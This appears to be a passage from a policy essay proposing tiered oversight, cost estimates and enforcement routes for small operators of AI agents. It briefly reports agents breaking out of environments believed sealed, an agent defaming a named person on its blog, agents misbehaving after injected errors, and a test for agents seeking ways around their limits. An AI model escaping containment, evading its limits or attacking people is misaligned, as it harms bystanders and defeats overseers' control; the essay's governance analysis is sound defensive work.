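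Operators should answer the second question as if their own checks had failed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A sent email, for example, is permanent whether or not a supervisor approved it.

If the agent only drafts an email and the operator sends it, the agent has no write access. An operator could abuse this distinction by pasting 500 drafts into a mail program, so anyone who sends more than 20 unsolicited agent-written messages should stay in Tier 3.

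### The four tiers

Duties accumulate, so each tier includes those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Typical project | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | A hosted model reads public pages | A one-page self-declaration, with no wait for an answer | Crawling courtesies; caps on time and spending; a stop switch the operator has tried |
| 2. Contained work | The agent runs downloaded code, or logs in to an account with few powers | A copy of the allowlist with the declaration; spot checks on one project in ten | A sandbox, an allowlist, and a log outside the sandbox |
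| 3. Contact | The agent writes to outsiders, or could leak their private data | One trained reviewer approves the campaign's limits | A person reads each message before it goes out; each message names the operator; the agent pauses after the first ten |
| 4. High hazard | The agent practises hacking, or has write access and a capable model without safeguards | A group that includes an outside engineer reviews the plan and tests the barriers | A sealed network, unless the reviewers accept a reason to open it; live alerts to someone who can stop the run within minutes |

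The declaration would list the model, the agent's highest level of access, the people it could affect, its limits and its end date. It would also identify who can stop the agent and who answers complaints. King wants institutions to draw up a "responsibility map" of this kind before they deploy any autonomous system. In a two-person lab, one person might hold every role, which is fine if that person can be reached. Under Pennock's account of authorship, scientists who use agents owe answers to the public as well as to colleagues, so the declaration needs a contact address that outsiders can find. Operators without an institution could publish it on the agent's project page.

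*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports a similar division. An agent can do low-risk reading as long as it is logged, but it needs fresh approval from the owner to send external messages, make payments or delete anything. People must also be able to withdraw permission partway through a task, which a consent screen at the start doesn't allow, so even Tier 1 includes a stop switch.

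At every tier, an operator whose agent causes trouble should stop it, save the records and tell the people affected the same day. A confidential report can come later.

### What moves a project up

Operators can easily overlook a change of model because the provider may make it. Mythos 5.1 was an improvement on Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, but the next change may not be an improvement. Before switching, operators should answer the three questions again and run a short test on saved pages. The test should include one task with no solution, to see whether the agent gives up or looks for a way around its limits.

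A project also needs a fresh review when it gains new tools, passwords, private data, wider network access or more independence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) moves a system towards a higher tier if it acts on the outside world for long periods under delegated authority, or if it can launch further agents. For small operators, a sensible version would move a Tier 2 or Tier 3 project to a higher tier if it runs overnight with nobody on call. A literature agent that reads slowly overnight could stay in Tier 1.

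A justified complaint should send a project back for review, whatever its tier. Projects can also move to a lower tier. If a reviewer has read 50 messages and found nothing wrong, the operator might reasonably read only a sample of routine replies, but should still read every first message to a stranger.

### Three cases

The doctoral student with the soil-sensor agent would start in Tier 3 because the agent emails an author. The project could drop to Tier 2 if the student sent the email after the agent drafted it, downloaded the paywalled papers by hand, and used an allowlist to limit package downloads. The student could then file the declaration and begin that afternoon, provided the lab already has a sandbox.

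Suppose the student later switches to GLM-5.3 on the lab's own server to save money. The project returns to Tier 3, even though the agent still can't write to anyone. That seems like too much oversight for a literature search. If the lab's sandbox had a standing approval, a reviewer would check the sandbox once and the approval would cover every similar project.

A three-person startup might test whether GLM-5.3 can break into a simulated company network. That project belongs in Tier 4 even if the founders intend to keep it offline, because several of the summer's break-ins began in environments that people believed were sealed. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) concludes from those cases that testing a highly capable agent can itself be a high-risk operation, and that an identifiable person must be accountable for it.

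The founders would pay an outside engineer to try to open a real web page from inside the sandbox. They would give the fictional company an address ending in .test, which nobody can register, so that it can't match a real business. They would solve each challenge themselves first and give the agent a way to abandon it. Five 12-hour runs would require somebody to be on call for 60 hours, a serious burden for three people. They could, and perhaps should, reduce it with shorter runs.

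Finally, a hobbyist's agent answers questions on public forums and writes a blog. If it runs on a hosted model, it is in Tier 3. The blog counts even though it belongs to the hobbyist, because a false post about a named person can spread before anyone removes it, and MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh from its own blog. The hobbyist would have to read every post, which would take 20 minutes a day for ten posts at two minutes each. The hobbyist would also have to give other forum users a working contact address, but could use a pseudonym, as Wikipedia's bot operators do. The forum's moderators are the obvious reviewers, if they are willing.

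With a capable downloaded model, the same project moves to Tier 4, and the hobbyist is unlikely to find anyone to review it. The practical answer is to remove the agent's ability to post, which moves the project down to Tier 2 because the agent only reads pages and drafts replies. Some hobbyists will feel this spoils the fun, and those who want to see what an agent does when left alone can let it post on a private forum with invited friends.

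### What it would cost a university

Suppose a university has 400 agent projects a year, with 260 in Tier 1, 100 in Tier 2, 36 in Tier 3 and four in Tier 4. This split is a guess with weak support. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The support is weak because the messages were mostly from conversations rather than agent projects, and drafting a paper is different from having write access.

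The times for formal review come from the US government's estimates for the revised Common Rule. According to Federal Register (2017), a full review of a new project takes the institution 11.68 hours and the investigators 13.65, or 25.33 in total. Expedited review takes them 5.84 and 7.15 hours, or 12.99 in total. Both estimates are based on a 1998 survey, and the government assumed that full review takes the institution twice as long as expedited review.

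For Tier 1, the estimate allows 15 minutes for the form and 15 for the office. The time for the form is consistent with a trial described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, in which investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to complete an online questionnaire for low-risk studies. Tier 2 allows an hour each for the form and the office, which is also a guess. Tiers 3 and 4 use the government's figures for expedited and full review.

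| Item | Number | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 260 | 0.5 | 130 |
| Tier 2 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Tier 3 | 36 | 12.99 | 468 |
| Tier 4 | 4 | 25.33 | 101 |
| Two 15-minute checks after model changes | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Graded total | | | 1,099 |
| Full review of everything | 400 | 25.33 | 10,132 |

Full review would take about nine times as long as the graded scheme. If the operators do the model checks, the university's share is about 420 hours under the graded scheme, or a quarter of one full-time job, and about 4,670 hours under full review, or nearly three full-time jobs.

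The gap would remain even if some of these estimates were far off. If 150 projects belonged in Tier 1, 130 in Tier 2, 100 in Tier 3 and 20 in Tier 4, the graded total would rise to about 2,340 hours. The US drug regulator, the FDA, estimates that a board needs only two to three hours to review and discuss a study. Replacing the institution's 11.68 hours with three would reduce the time for full review of everything to 6,660 hours, still six times the original graded total.

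These totals leave out the controls, which would take the same time under either system. Sandboxes for the 140 projects above Tier 1 would take 1,400 hours, at ten hours each. Reading 50 messages for each Tier 3 project, at two minutes a message, would add 60 hours, and 60 hours on call for each Tier 4 project would add 240. With the controls included, the graded scheme takes roughly 2,800 hours, about a quarter of the other system's 11,800. Sandboxes take by far the most time of the three controls, so a shared one that the university maintains would probably save more time than any change to the forms.

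### Who could enforce the duties?

King's principle is that responsibility should depend on who controls an action, who knows the risk and who can prevent harm. Several organisations have some control over small operators, though often only after a project has started.

| Operator | Before the start | During the run | Where nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | The university, through its accounts and network; the funder, through grant conditions | The university; the model provider; the cloud host | A student uses a personal laptop and account at home |
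| Nonprofit | The funder | The model provider; the cloud host | It pays its own way and runs a downloaded model on its own machines |
| Startup | An insurer, investor or large customer that makes the duties a condition | The model provider; the cloud host | It has no such backer and owns its hardware |
| Hobbyist | A website that approves automated accounts | The website; the model provider; the cloud host | A downloaded model runs at home and posts where nobody checks |

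Universities have the most power because they can withdraw an account, disconnect a machine and discipline the person responsible. Funders can withhold money, but they rarely check on a project week to week. An insurer could ask for a sandbox before covering a startup against cyber claims, but it would care mainly about incidents that lead to claims, so it has little reason to worry about unwanted email.

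Conferences can refuse a paper, but their questions to researchers often don't cover risks to bystanders. The checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks about IRB approval for research on human subjects. *AgentFugue* (2026), a paper on groups of agents, correctly answers "NA" because it involves no such research, but reviewers can't learn from that answer where the agents went online. USENIX Security has better guidelines, which *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes. They require researchers to list everyone with a stake in the work, match each possible harm to a precaution and explain why they went ahead.

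Reviewers can also request evidence. For *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), academic researchers gave agents harmless tasks and then introduced errors, which often led the agents to misbehave. At the peer reviewers' request, the researchers audited every outgoing connection and found no unauthorised contact with third parties. The request was a good one, but it came after the experiment, too late to prevent any harm.

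Model providers and cloud hosts can act during a run, but they can't tell whether a person read a message before approving it. For a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home, the scheme is only advice, because nobody can enforce these duties in advance. Websites can still block the agent, and a court can act later if someone identifies the operator.

### Small operators have done little harm so far

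AI companies and professional testers were responsible for the serious break-ins of 2026, often with safeguards turned off. The known cases from small operators are mild by comparison, such as a hobbyist's agent insulting a programmer, and the audit in *Agent Meltdowns* found nothing to report. A sceptic could fairly ask why 400 university projects should fill in forms because of such cases.

This is a strong argument against full review of everything, but a much weaker one against a 15-minute form, particularly when nobody knows how often small operators' agents cause trouble. Downloadable models tend to match the hacking skills of hosted ones within a year, so small operators will soon have the abilities that made the summer's incidents serious. If two years of declarations and complaints turn up almost nothing in Tier 1, universities should drop the form for that tier and keep the crawling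 courtesies.

### Rules could push research into large companies

A company with a compliance department can comply with a new rule more easily than a professor with two students. King warns that AI could produce a "new scientific aristocracy" of a few states, companies and universities. Industry already has much more money. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the startup Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars and that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round. If small labs couldn't comply, the loss would extend beyond science, because they also do some of the independent testing of large companies' models.

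Grading oversight by risk answers much of this objection, because most small projects would need only a form or a sandbox. Large companies should meet the same duties for the same kind of project, and their hacking tests would put many of them in Tier 4. But the objection remains strong for small groups whose projects fall in that tier. *Agent Meltdowns* lacked the resources to host a full copy of the internet for its agents, and a startup could give up on a worthwhile test for the same reason. Funders could reduce the problem by paying for shared test environments, without which Tier 4 will stop some useful research.

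### Operators might not tell the truth

People with the most to hide have the most reason to choose Tier 1, and even honest people make mistakes. In the trial of the online questionnaire, which covered 542 studies at ten universities, the questionnaire's result matched the ethics board's in 81% of the 264 cases that investigators completed. At least ten of the disagreements arose because a university had stricter rules than the law, and up to 23 because investigators misunderstood which kinds of study are exempt. The Association for Psychological Science suggests that agreement might have reached 94% without these two problems. Another 120 studies raised warnings because investigators seemed confused about the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

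The University of Wisconsin–Madison lets staff certify for themselves that a quality-improvement project isn't human-subjects research. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) reports that submissions to the university's ethics board then dropped sharply. The drop shows that self-certification saves work, but not that everyone answered correctly.

A university can check some answers about agents against its own records. If a student declares that an agent only reads, but the proxy's log shows 200 form submissions, the office can ask the student to explain them. Questions about tools are also easier to answer than questions about human subjects, since a question like "Can it send email?" needs no legal definition. Full review would not solve the problem of false answers, because people can lie to a committee too, and a four-month wait gives them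 more reason to avoid review. Someone determined to lie could escape either system by using a personal laptop.

### The tiers will go out of date

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that autonomous science had moved faster in one year than their earlier plan anticipated. Official lists tend to change more slowly. The revised Common Rule requires the government to review its list of studies eligible for expedited review every eight years, but HHS's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* page still links to a list from 1998. If a university named today's dangerous models in its rules, it could easily still be enforcing those rules long after better models had replaced the ones listed.

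Two of the three questions should stay useful as models improve. Whether an agent can post to an outside site will still have a clear answer, and a sent email will still be impossible to take back. The question about models will need regular updates, so the list of capable models belongs in a separate document that the university's security office updates every three months. If the office misses an update, operators should treat any new downloadable model as capable until the list is current again.

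The rest of the scheme should expire, perhaps after two years, unless someone decides to renew it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends treating rules for agents as hypotheses to test, because principles that work for human institutions may not work for agents. A university could try the scheme in half its departments first and compare their complaints, incidents and delays with those in the other half. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare after one year, but the university would learn how long the forms take and how many projects people had put in the wrong tier.
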